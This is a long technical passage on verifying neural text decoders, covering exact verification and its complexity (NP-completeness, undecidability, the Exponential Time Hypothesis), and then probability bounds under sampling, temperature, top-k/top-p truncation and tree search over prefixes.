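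If the maximum is positive, some input keeps the decoder writing through all K steps, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. If the maximum is negative, the decoder emits the end marker within K steps for every input. Suppose K = 3 and the differences for one input are 2.1, 0.4 and −0.7. The smallest is −0.7, so the decoder stops at the third step. If the decoder stops earlier, its remaining copies process a meaningless continuation, but this cannot make the smallest difference positive.

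Unlike a stability certificate, this claim can hold even if the tokens change, for example if the caption "6, 1" becomes "5, 1". The solver accounts for every token sequence that the region can produce, without listing them. Each choice of token is already a variable in the program, so the same encoding could handle other claims about tokens, such as a claim that a certain word never appears.

### Captions of one to three digits

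Wang and colleagues tested the method on a network that captions an image by listing its handwritten digits from left to right. Each image was 112 pixels wide and 28 high and contained one to three MNIST digits. A four-layer image encoder passed its output to a recurrent decoder with ReLU activations and 32 hidden units. The network captioned 91.2 percent of test images correctly, and its captions for the training images never had more than three digits.

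The input region was a box around an image, and the claim was that no image in the box gets a caption longer than the correct one. The solver, a general-purpose integer optimisation program called SCIP, had 30 minutes per image. For small pixel changes, SCIP proved the claim. For larger changes, it often ran out of time, leaving many images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Gradient search gave results consistent with these proofs. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a search on 100 images found no change of up to 0.01 that lengthened a caption. At 0.1, it changed one caption from "6, 1" to "6, 1, 1", and at 0.25 it changed another from "3" to "3, 3, 5, 3". Neither method gives an answer for radii between those where proofs succeed and those where attacks succeed.

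The experiment did not resolve the doubt that had prompted it, because Wang and colleagues ran the exact verifier only on the digit network. The doubt arose from Show-and-Tell, a full-size model that captions photographs, on which gradient search had largely failed. In 500 attempts with pixel changes of up to 0.5, the search produced only one caption of more than 20 words. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model's strong bias toward short captions and to saturated gates in its LSTM decoder. LSTM gates use sigmoid functions, which ReLU-style inequalities cannot represent exactly.

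### Exact verification and transformers

Transformers have a similar problem, because linear constraints can only approximate attention. A method that encloses attention between linear bounds is sound but incomplete. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) cites four earlier approaches to verifying transformers and notes that none is complete.

Branch and bound can also branch on tokens. *BEAVER* (2025) applies it to large language models by building a tree of prefixes, running the model once for each unfinished prefix it expands, and bounding the probability that a response meets a requirement. This fully accounts for generated tokens being fed back into the model, but only for one fixed prompt, whereas the integer program covers a whole region of inputs but is limited to a small ReLU decoder. Extending the tree search to a region of inputs would require bounds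 on the logits over that region for every prefix in the tree.

In principle, such a verifier could settle almost every claim about texts of a fixed length, even with softmax attention, by repeatedly dividing the latent region into smaller pieces and following every candidate token on each piece. Running the decoder on any latent vector z, and following every tied token wherever there is a tie, gives a finite list of texts. At each step of these texts, every token that is not followed has a logit strictly below the maximum. Because the logits are continuous, it stays below the maximum throughout a small enough region around z, and sufficiently tight bounds will prove this.

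If the claim holds for every text on the list, the verifier can therefore certify it for that whole small region. Finitely many such regions cover any closed and bounded latent region, so the splitting eventually ends. If the claim is false at a latent vector without ties, the decoder produces the same wrong text at all nearby vectors, so testing enough points will find a counterexample. The procedure may run forever only if the claim depends on how the decoder breaks ties. Interval arithmetic is precise enough for this argument because its bounds converge to the true values as the regions shrink.

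However, this can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Halving every side of a 30-dimensional box produces 2³⁰ smaller boxes, more than a billion, and a proof may require many rounds of halving. Tighter bounds reduce the number of rounds.

### Fixed length: decidable but NP-complete

Exact verification is decidable for a decoder made of linear layers and ReLUs when the output length is fixed. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs are active and which token wins at each step, the remaining constraints are linear, and a linear program can determine whether any latent vector in a box satisfies them. There are finitely many combinations of active ReLUs and winning tokens, so checking them all always gives the right answer in finite time.

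Three steps of a decoder with 32 ReLUs per step and 11 possible tokens allow up to 2⁹⁶ × 11³ cases, or about 10³². Branch and bound is useful because it can rule out large groups of cases at once.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's size). The question "Is there a counterexample?" belongs to NP because one linear program can check a proof that lists the active ReLUs and winning tokens. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, which is the P versus NP question.

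Zhang and colleagues' point about image classifiers implies that decoder verification is hard, since a classifier is in effect a decoder that writes one token. A direct construction from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three different variables, or their negations, with "or".

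Give each logical variable one entry x_i of the latent vector, between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", let the decoder compute

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

When the entries are whole numbers, this term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To discourage fractions, add a penalty for each variable equal to its distance from the nearest whole number, which a ReLU can compute as

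x_i − max(0, 2x_i − 1).

Let S be the sum of all the clause terms and penalties, and let the decoder have two tokens with logits ℓ_A = 0.5 − S and ℓ_B = 0.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, S is 0 there and the decoder chooses A. If none does, S is at least 1 everywhere, so the decoder always chooses B. This bound holds because rounding each entry of a latent vector to the nearest whole number leaves at least one clause false, and that clause's term is then 1. Rounding raises the term by at most the sum of the penalties of its three variables, so the term and those penalties added up to at least 1 before rounding.

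The decoder can output A if and only if the clauses have a solution, so proving that it never outputs A is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. The construction needs only one decoding step and one layer of ReLUs, so exact verification is hard even before any token feeds back into the decoder.

Running a greedy decoder on one input is easy, because it takes one pass of the network per token. Finding the most probable text is much harder. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete for a single-layer ReLU network, even if the text's length is at most polynomial in the network's size (*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, 2017). They see this as some justification for greedy decoding and similar shortcuts.

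### Unlimited length: undecidable in exact arithmetic

Suppose a decoder has no length limit and we want to verify that it eventually stops. Chen and colleagues studied recurrent networks with one layer of ReLUs, rational weights and exact arithmetic. They built on Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 proof that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts.

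One of the networks that Chen and colleagues describe has only two tokens, an ordinary one and the end marker, and simulates one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. At step t, the ordinary token has logit t + 1. The end marker has logit −(t + 1) while the machine runs. If the machine halts after T steps, the end marker's logit from then on is

2t − 3T − 4.

This exceeds t + 1 when t is greater than 3T + 5. For a machine that halts after 10 steps, greedy decoding first picks the end marker at step 36. If the machine never halts, it picks the ordinary token at every step.

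Chen and colleagues use this network to prove that no algorithm can always determine whether the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. With the same logits, a greedy decoder stops if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a greedy decoder stops. The problem is undecidable because the number of steps is unlimited. The network has only one starting state, so there is no latent region to cover, and the verifier can run every step exactly, including the argmax. No computable formula based on the network's size can bound the length of its text, even for networks that do stop, because such a formula would also solve the halting problem.

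The simulation needs unlimited precision as well as unlimited length. A neuron can store a whole text by multiplying its value by a fixed base at each step and adding a code for the new symbol. With two symbols and base 3, a text of 1,000 symbols takes about 1,585 bits, but a real decoder often stores each value in 16 bits.

According to Sälzer and colleagues, Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers with both an encoder and a decoder are also Turing-complete under idealised assumptions, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine. The proof assumes unlimited precision and hardmax attention, which puts all its weight on the positions with the highest score. Almost every verification question about such models is then undecidable.

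Sälzer and colleagues show that verifying a transformer can be undecidable even without a decoder. They prove this for the problem of deciding whether an encoder that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. In their model, texts can have any length, attention uses hardmax, and each position's embedding contains its index i and the sum of the whole numbers up to i.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which the first row has one tile, the second two, and so on. Rules restrict which tiles can be next to or below each other, and the puzzle is to decide whether some finite triangle follows the rules, starts with one given tile and ends with another. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle. Writing out a triangle row by row gives a text with one token per tile. The first two layers of the encoder compute the row and column of each token. In the third layer, one attention head attends to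 the previous token, another to the next, and a third to the tile directly below. For example, token 2 is the first tile of the second row, and the tile below it is token 4. The last layer checks that every comparison succeeded. The encoder therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

The problem remains undecidable for the log-precision transformers studied by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This is enough to store the numbers in the tiling proof exactly, because they grow only polynomially with the length. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds if softmax replaces hardmax.

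### Finite precision and finite context

Real decoders store each value in a fixed number of bits and usually have a maximum text length. Either limit can restore decidability. If a text can have at most T tokens, there are only finitely many possible texts. Fixed-width numbers leave only finitely many representable vectors in a latent region, so a verifier could in principle run the deployed program on every vector, which would also account for rounding and ties.

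Even whether a recurrent decoder ever stops is decidable if its numbers have fixed width. With 32 hidden units of 16 bits each, the decoder has at most 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, states. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so if a state occurs twice, the decoder loops forever. It therefore either stops within 2⁵¹² steps or never stops. An algorithm for deciding this therefore exists, although exhaustive testing at this scale is impossible in practice.

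This argument does not cover transformers, whose stored keys and values grow with the text. Sälzer and colleagues prove decidability for their fixed-width encoders with a different argument. With a limited number of bits, attention cannot distinguish all very long texts. If an encoder accepts a long enough text, it therefore also accepts a shorter one made by cutting out part of it. Only texts up to a certain length need checking, although that length can be exponential in the size of the encoder.

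Sälzer and colleagues prove that the remaining problem is still NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use any positional embedding. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP.

The problem remains hard when the length of the text is limited, and how hard depends on how the limit is written. If the limit is written in unary, with one mark per token, the problem is NP-complete for encoders of the kind in the tiling proof. If it is written in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a short binary number can specify a very long text. The unary case is the better comparison for a verifier that unrolls a decoder, since the verifier must build a copy of the network for every token.

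### Hardness in the worst case

An NP-completeness result concerns a problem's hardest instances, and the decoder built from 3-SAT clauses is unlike anything we would expect training on ordinary text to produce. If a trained decoder has wide margins over a small latent region, the verifier may have to follow only one sequence.

The hardness results also apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete, so they do not cover CROWN, which is incomplete. If P differs from NP, every sound verifier that always runs in polynomial time fails to certify some true claims. Because verification is undecidable for the idealised models, every sound verifier for them leaves some true claims unproved, even with unlimited time.

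NP-completeness does not show how quickly the running time must grow, so researchers use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The construction above uses one latent entry per variable, so if the hypothesis is true, exact verification with n latent dimensions also takes time exponential in n in the worst case.

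In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length, the new algorithm counts the solutions of a problem with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The O hides constants that do not depend on n or m. For every c > 0, the second exponent eventually becomes smaller than cn, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. Both companies formalised their results in the proof checker Lean.

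Lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis, including the one for latent dimensions, now need another justification, though, as Computational Complexity points out, they may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't automatically speed up verification, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can add many variables. For this reason, it doesn't improve on the best known algorithms for Subset Sum, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps to decide whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target.

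Subset Sum also fits into a single decoding step. If the numbers are a₁, …, a_n and the target is b, replace the clause terms in the construction with

|a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n − b|

and multiply each penalty by the largest of the numbers. The same rounding argument shows that the decoder can choose A if and only if some of the numbers add up to b. An exact verifier whose running time grew less than exponentially with the latent dimension would therefore beat every known algorithm for Subset Sum. This is not a proof that no such verifier exists, but it shows that the refutation has not provided one.

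P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The NP-completeness, NEXPTIME and undecidability results are unaffected because they don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The refutation also doesn't change the size of problem that solvers can handle in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's fastest version is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers, which adds a new clause after each failed branch to avoid similar failures later.

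## What changes when tokens are sampled?

A decoder that samples can write many different texts from one latent vector, so a claim about "the output" no longer refers to a single text. At each step, the decoder draws token v with softmax probability p_v ∝ exp(ℓ_v). A verifier can fix the random draws, which makes the decoder deterministic again, or it can bound the probabilities.

### Why a claim about every sample fails

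Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because the exponential function is never zero. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string up to the length limit has a positive probability too. A claim about all possible samples is therefore a claim about all strings within that limit.

The claim that a review generator writes only reviews that a classifier labels positive is true only if the classifier labels every string positive, and then it would be true of any generator. Otherwise the claim is false even for a single latent vector, so using a smaller region or tighter bounds cannot make it true.

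Unlikely tokens matter in practice. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, estimates that the implausible tokens at a step typically have a few percent of the probability between them. If they together have 3 percent at every step, the chance that a 500-token text contains none of them is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million.

A useful claim must therefore account for how likely the bad texts are, as *BEAVER* does for a single prompt. For a latent region, the corresponding claim is that the probability of an acceptable text is above some threshold at every latent vector in the region.

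### Fixing the random numbers

The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the network. For every token v, the decoder draws a number U_v uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

G_v = −log(−log U_v),

which has a standard Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest ℓ_v + G_v. Token v wins with probability exactly p_v, so this is the same as sampling from the softmax.

To see why, let E_v = −log U_v. The token with the highest ℓ_v + G_v also has the lowest E_v/exp(ℓ_v). This quotient has an exponential distribution with rate exp(ℓ_v). If S is the sum of all the rates, the probability density for token v having the lowest quotient, with value x, is exp(ℓ_v) × exp(−Sx). Integrating over x from 0 to infinity gives exp(ℓ_v)/S, which is p_v.

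*Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) points out that sampling becomes a deterministic map from the noise to the whole text when the noise for all positions is fixed. The decoder is then greedy on logits shifted by the noise, so it has all the obstacles of greedy decoding. The same induction along one prefix also works, but the margin is now the gap between the two highest noisy scores. The limit e_t on how far a logit can move does not change, because the noise is the same for every latent vector.

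The earlier choice between "good" and "great" shows the effect. Let

ℓ_good = 7.4 + 0.7z and ℓ_great = 6.3 − 0.6z, with z in [−1, 1],

and ignore all other tokens. Without noise, the choice changes at about z = −0.85. If the noise is −0.2 for "good" and 1.4 for "great", the lead of "good" becomes 1.3z − 0.5, so the choice changes at about z = 0.38 instead. If the noise is 1.5 and −0.3, the lead becomes 2.9 + 1.3z, which is at least 1.6, so the decoder writes "good" throughout the region. Some draws therefore have a certificate even though greedy decoding has none.

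This model of sampling matches much of the software in use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern inference engines sample with the Gumbel-max trick. Its method uses a shared random seed to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. A trusted copy of the model processes the provider's text with the same noise, and more than 98 percent of its token choices match the provider's. Rounding explains the remaining differences. If mismatches were independent, a 98 percent match rate per token would leave only about 13 percent of 100-token texts without a mismatch. A certificate for a fixed draw therefore needs a rounding allowance, as a greedy one does.

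Researchers also reuse sampling noise to see what a model would have written from a different input. The method in *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise that would have produced a student's text, changes the model's input and generates a new text with the same noise. This tests a single changed input rather than a whole region of inputs.

### Counting certified draws

A certificate for one draw of the noise applies only to runs that use that draw. To learn about other runs, a verifier can take many independent draws and attempt a stability certificate for each.

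Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers with random weights. Each sample of the weights gives an ordinary network, which they verify over the whole input region. They then count the successes. To estimate the true share to within θ, with a probability of at most γ of being wrong, it is enough to take

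n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. For θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, that is 26,492 samples. Cardelli and colleagues also use a sharper bound for shares near 0 or 1. With the same θ and γ, it requires only about 2,480 samples if a 99.9 percent confidence interval already places the share above 98 percent.

If all 300 draws pass, then with 99 percent confidence the text is constant over the region for at least 98.4 percent of all possible draws. If the true share were lower, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be less than 1 percent. An incomplete verifier also gives a valid lower bound, because its false alarms can only reduce the number of successes. The confidence level accounts only for the randomness of the noise, since each successful proof covers every latent vector in the region.

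This share also limits how much any probability can vary. If 95 percent of draws give a constant text, moving the latent vector within the region changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, because the outcome can change on only the other 5 percent of draws. In the example, the word is constant for 53 percent of draws and changes on the other 47 percent. The probability of "good" rises by the same 47 points, from 45 percent at z = −1 to 92 percent at z = 1.

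We can calculate how often a single step will pass. Suppose no logit moves by more than e over the region, so a step passes if the winner's lead exceeds 2e. Token v wins by more than 2e exactly when it would still win with its logit lowered by 2e, which happens with probability

p_v / (p_v + (1 − p_v) × exp(2e)).

This is at least p_v × exp(−2e). Summing over all tokens shows that a step passes with probability at least exp(−2e), and a text of T tokens with probability at least exp(−2eT), if e is valid on every prefix the decoder may sample. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, this guarantees only 13.5 percent. But if the decoder is confident and gives one token a probability of 99 percent at every step, about 96 percent of draws pass.

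*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the count with a calculation that holds with certainty. It certifies whole boxes of weights and adds up their probabilities. Boxes of noise would not work well for text, because 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 require 3.2 million noise values. Even a box that covers 99 percent of each value's distribution has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰.

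### Bounding the probability of a text

Output probabilities change smoothly as the latent vector moves, even though individual outputs jump. When two tokens have logits of 3.00 and 2.99, their probabilities relative to each other are 50.25 and 49.75 percent. Swapping the logits changes the greedy choice but moves each probability by only half a percentage point. For a fixed prefix, the softmax probabilities are continuous functions of the latent vector. The probability of a text is a product of such functions, so it is also continuous, as is the probability of any set of texts up to a fixed length.

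Let e again limit the change in every logit between the reference point z₀ and any other z in the region. The log-probability of token v is

log p_v = ℓ_v − log(sum of exp(ℓ_u) over all tokens u).

The first term changes by at most e. Each term in the sum changes by a factor between exp(−e) and exp(e), so the sum does too, and its logarithm changes by at most e. The token's log-probability therefore changes by at most 2e. The log-probability of a text of T tokens is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it changes by at most 2eT. Kasa and colleagues prove the same kind of bound, which grows in proportion to length, for classifiers that score a text by adding its tokens' log-probabilities.

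For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the total is 2, so the probability of the text changes by a factor between exp(−2) = 0.14 and exp(2) = 7.4. A 100-token text with probability 10⁻¹² at z₀ therefore has probability at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹² anywhere in the region. For e = 0.1, the upper factor is exp(20), or about 490 million, so the bound is useless for most purposes.

Even e = 0.01 is a strict limit, since Du and colleagues measured a typical shift of 0.026 between two 16-bit formats. The bound can be tightened if many logits move together. Kasa and colleagues replace 2e with the largest signed logit change minus the smallest, so a shift common to all logits cancels. The same replacement is valid here.

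The limit must hold on every prefix that the text uses but need not hold on others, so the verifier needs bounds on only T prefixes for one text.

The 2e rule also appears in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the distribution of an output. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) treats softmax sampling as a standard privacy mechanism and gives the same limit per token. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) describes how to enforce a limit by clipping the logits to a fixed range. A decoder could clip the difference between each logit and its value at z₀, which would guarantee the bound e on every prefix without bound propagation. But clipping at 0.01 would almost eliminate the latent vector's influence on the next token.

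### From one text to any event

An event is a set of texts, such as all texts that contain an insult. If the limit e holds on every prefix, each text's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2eT), and so does the event's probability, which is the sum over its texts. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, an event with a probability of one in a million at z₀ has a probability of at most 7.4 in a million elsewhere.

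A coupling argument bounds the difference in probability instead of the ratio. A coupling runs two random processes on shared randomness in a way that preserves the distribution of each. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

d = ½ × (sum of |p_v − q_v| over all tokens v),

which is also the largest difference in probability they can give to any event. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, explain how to draw one token from each distribution so that the two agree with probability 1 − d.

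Suppose the decoder runs from z₀ and from z, with such a coupling at each step while the prefixes match. If d is at most D on every prefix, the chance of a first disagreement at any given step is at most D. Over T steps, the two texts differ with probability at most TD. An event can occur in one text and not in the other only if the texts differ, so its probability changes by at most TD.

The limit on the logits gives an upper bound on D. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves that the total variation between distributions p and q is at most tanh(H/4), where H is the largest value of log(p_v/q_v) minus the smallest. Logit changes of at most e make H at most 2e, so D is at most tanh(e/2). Two tokens are enough to reach this bound, since changing their logits from (e, 0) to (0, e) lowers the first token's probability by exactly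 tanh(e/2).

Sharing Gumbel noise couples the tokens slightly less efficiently. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two tokens then agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). Substituting d = tanh(e/2) gives exp(−e) per token, so the texts from z₀ and one other latent vector agree with probability at least exp(−eT). The earlier guarantee of exp(−2eT) is lower because it requires the text to be the same at every latent vector in the region at once.

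For long texts, TD is usually pessimistic, because changes in log-probability at different steps partly cancel. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, generate text from private documents and limit how far any one document can move the logits. Their privacy theorem implies that the average log-ratio between the two text distributions, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most Te²/2. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half this divergence. The probability of any event therefore changes by at most

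e√T / 2.

The table compares the three bounds, with changes in probability in percentage points.

| e | T | Largest factor, exp(2eT) | Coupling bound, T × tanh(e/2) | Square-root bound, e√T/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.4 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 490 million | no information | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 490 million | no information | 50 |

The coupling bound can still be tighter when the decoder puts most of its probability on one token, because the actual distance at a step may be far below tanh(e/2). If one token has a probability of 99 percent at z₀ on every prefix, the distance per step is at most about 0.0002 for e = 0.01. Over 100 steps, the bound is then about 2 percentage points, compared with 50 if tanh(e/2) is used at each step.

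All three bounds require e to hold on every prefix the decoder might sample, and there are far too many to check. By the coupling argument, the verifier can instead check only the most likely prefixes. If the decoder at z₀ leaves this set with probability δ, the bound becomes TD + δ. For a single input, a tree search can find these prefixes and compute δ.

### Temperature

Many decoders divide the logits by a temperature τ before applying the softmax. This also divides any change in the logits by τ, so e/τ replaces e in every probability bound. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek uses a temperature of 0.6 in its web interface. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the largest factor from 7.4 to 28 and the square-root bound from 5 to 8.3 percentage points. A temperature above 1 tightens the bounds but also gives more probability to the implausible tokens.

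As τ approaches 0, the general bounds become useless, but a certificate for fixed noise can still succeed. In Karvonen and colleagues' form, the decoder chooses the token v with the highest ℓ_v + τG_v, so lowering τ shrinks the noise without changing the logits. The test then approaches the one for greedy decoding, because the probability that a step passes approaches 1 if the greedy margin exceeds 2e and 0 if the margin is smaller.

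### Top-k and top-p

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95. In both cases, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Because the removed tokens have a probability of exactly zero, a claim about every possible sample can be true. For top-k sampling, the verifier can adapt the candidate rule from greedy decoding by keeping token i unless at least k tokens have lower limits above u_i, the upper limit on token i's logit. For k = 1, this is the original rule. But with k = 50, a single latent vector can produce about 10³⁴ different 20-token texts, so checking them all is rarely practical.

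Truncation also brings back the jumps that sampling had smoothed out. Suppose top-p sampling uses p = 0.9 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.600, 0.301 and 0.099. The first two add up to 0.901, so the decoder never chooses the third. If the probabilities shift to 0.600, 0.299 and 0.101, the first two add up to only 0.899, so the decoder keeps the third token and its probability jumps from 0 to 0.101.

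In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then allows only "is", although "was" is also reasonable. If the probability of "is" fell just below 0.95, at least one other token would become possible.

At such a jump, no finite factor bounds the change in a text's probability. Vinod and colleagues ran into this problem because a token that drops out of the top k makes the privacy loss infinite. They instead sample from a larger set that doesn't depend on the private data. If no logit moves by more than e, the k-th highest logit falls by at most e, and the logit of a token that enters the top k rises by at most e. Every token that can enter therefore starts with a logit no more than 2e below the original k-th highest. In their experiments, including all of these tokens enlarged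 the set by only about 10 tokens.

Computing the top-k set once, at z₀, and using it for every z in a latent region would restore continuity over that region. But this changes the decoder, so the resulting bound does not apply to a decoder that recomputes the set at each z.

The order in which a decoder applies temperature and top-p also affects which tokens it can sample. Aboulalaâ describes applying the temperature first as the convention, whereas the algorithm that Karvonen and colleagues give truncates first. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, p = 0.95 and temperature τ = 0.5, truncating first keeps all three tokens. Applying the temperature first changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so top-p removes the third token. A verifier built for the wrong order could certify that the decoder never chooses a token that it sometimes chooses.

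Min-p sampling, also described in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), is easier to bound. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest token probability. At a temperature of 1 and a fraction of 0.1, it keeps tokens whose logits are within log 10, or about 2.3, of the highest logit. The verifier can check this from logit differences alone, but the sampling probabilities still jump when a token crosses the cut-off.

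With fixed noise, truncation adds another way for the text to change, because the winning token may drop out of the set of allowed tokens or a token with a higher noisy score may enter it. The verifier must rule out both, and must also rule out another token in the set overtaking the winner.

### What a user learns from each kind of claim

A certificate for one noise draw is useful to someone who knows the seed and wants to know whether a small change to the latent vector would have changed a particular text. It gives no information about a service that draws fresh noise for each request. For such a service, certifying many draws is useful because it estimates the fraction of draws for which the text stays the same throughout the region. But a text can stay the same and still be unacceptable, so the user also needs to check what the certified texts contain.

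Probability bounds limit the risk of a bad text directly, but only relative to the risk at z₀. The factor is more informative for rare events. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, it keeps an insult with a probability of one in a million at z₀ below 7.4 in a million, whereas the square-root bound only keeps it below about 5 percent. The square-root bound is better for common events. If an event has a probability of 30 percent at z₀, this bound keeps it between 25 and 35 percent, while the factor alone allows anything from 4 to 100 percent. Both bounds require a separate analysis of the decoder at z₀ to find the probability there.

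## How tightly can the probability of an unwanted output be bounded in practice?

Bounding the probability of an unwanted output over a latent region starts with computing that probability at one reference point. This is hard even for a single latent vector or prompt. A decoder gives the probability of any one text as a product of one factor per token, but an unwanted output usually covers a huge set of texts, and a verifier has to add up all their probabilities.

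### Why the exact probability is out of reach

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of T tokens ends in "love". If the decoder chose every token independently, one lookup at the last position would give this probability. In an autoregressive decoder, the last token depends on all the tokens before it, so computing the probability requires a sum over roughly |V|^T texts.

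Models with a short memory avoid this sum. In a Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before it, all histories that end in the same token have the same distribution over future tokens, so the computation needed to look K steps ahead grows like K|V|². For a neural decoder, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) put it at |V|^(K−1) in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and K = 5, these expressions come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the neural decoder and 10¹⁰ for the Markov chain.

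No clever algorithm is likely to remove this gap for every decoder. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Their proof starts from a logical formula with m variables. The decoder first writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability ½, which together assign true or false to every variable. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the decoder then writes the end marker. Otherwise it writes another token first. The probability that the text ends right after the m-th digit is therefore

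(number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m.

Three of the four assignments satisfy the formula "x₁ or x₂", so the probability is 0.75. Every next-token probability in this decoder is easy to compute, and only the sum is hard.

Even the probability of a single string can be hard to compute, because different token sequences can spell the same string. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that summing the probabilities of these sequences is #P-hard. They calculate that the Llama 2 vocabulary can split their paper's abstract in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways. The standard split usually has nearly all the probability, but Gemma-2B gives the standard split of "tongueless" only 47 percent and the split into "tongue" and "less" 52 percent. A verifier that looks for a forbidden word should therefore check the decoded string rather than one token sequence.

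### The tree and its frontier

These results concern exact values, so a verifier can still search for an interval that contains the probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, first released in December 2025 and since revised) does this for one prompt. Given a language model, the prompt and a test that accepts or rejects any complete response, it bounds the probability that the model's response passes the test.

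BEAVER stores the prefixes it has explored as a tree. The root is the empty prefix, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The leaves form the frontier, and each leaf is in one of three groups:

- complete responses that the test has accepted
- complete responses that the test has rejected
- unresolved leaves, which are unfinished prefixes or responses not yet tested.

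The lower bound is the total probability of the first group. The upper bound adds the unresolved probability, since all of it might still lead to acceptable responses. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, BEAVER runs the test on it. Otherwise, BEAVER expands it by running the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

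Suppose a decoder has three tokens, "good", "bad" and the end marker, and a response is acceptable if it does not contain "bad". The first token is "good" with probability 0.5, "bad" with probability 0.3 and the end marker with probability 0.2. After "good", the probabilities are 0.2 for "good", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for the end marker.

| Action | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
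| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| Expand the empty prefix | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | [0, 0.70] |
| Expand "good" (0.50) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | [0, 0.65] |
| Test "good" with end marker (0.35) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | [0.35, 0.65] |
| Test the empty response (0.20) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | [0.55, 0.65] |

After two expansions, the interval is only 0.10 wide. The unresolved probability belongs to responses that start with "good good".

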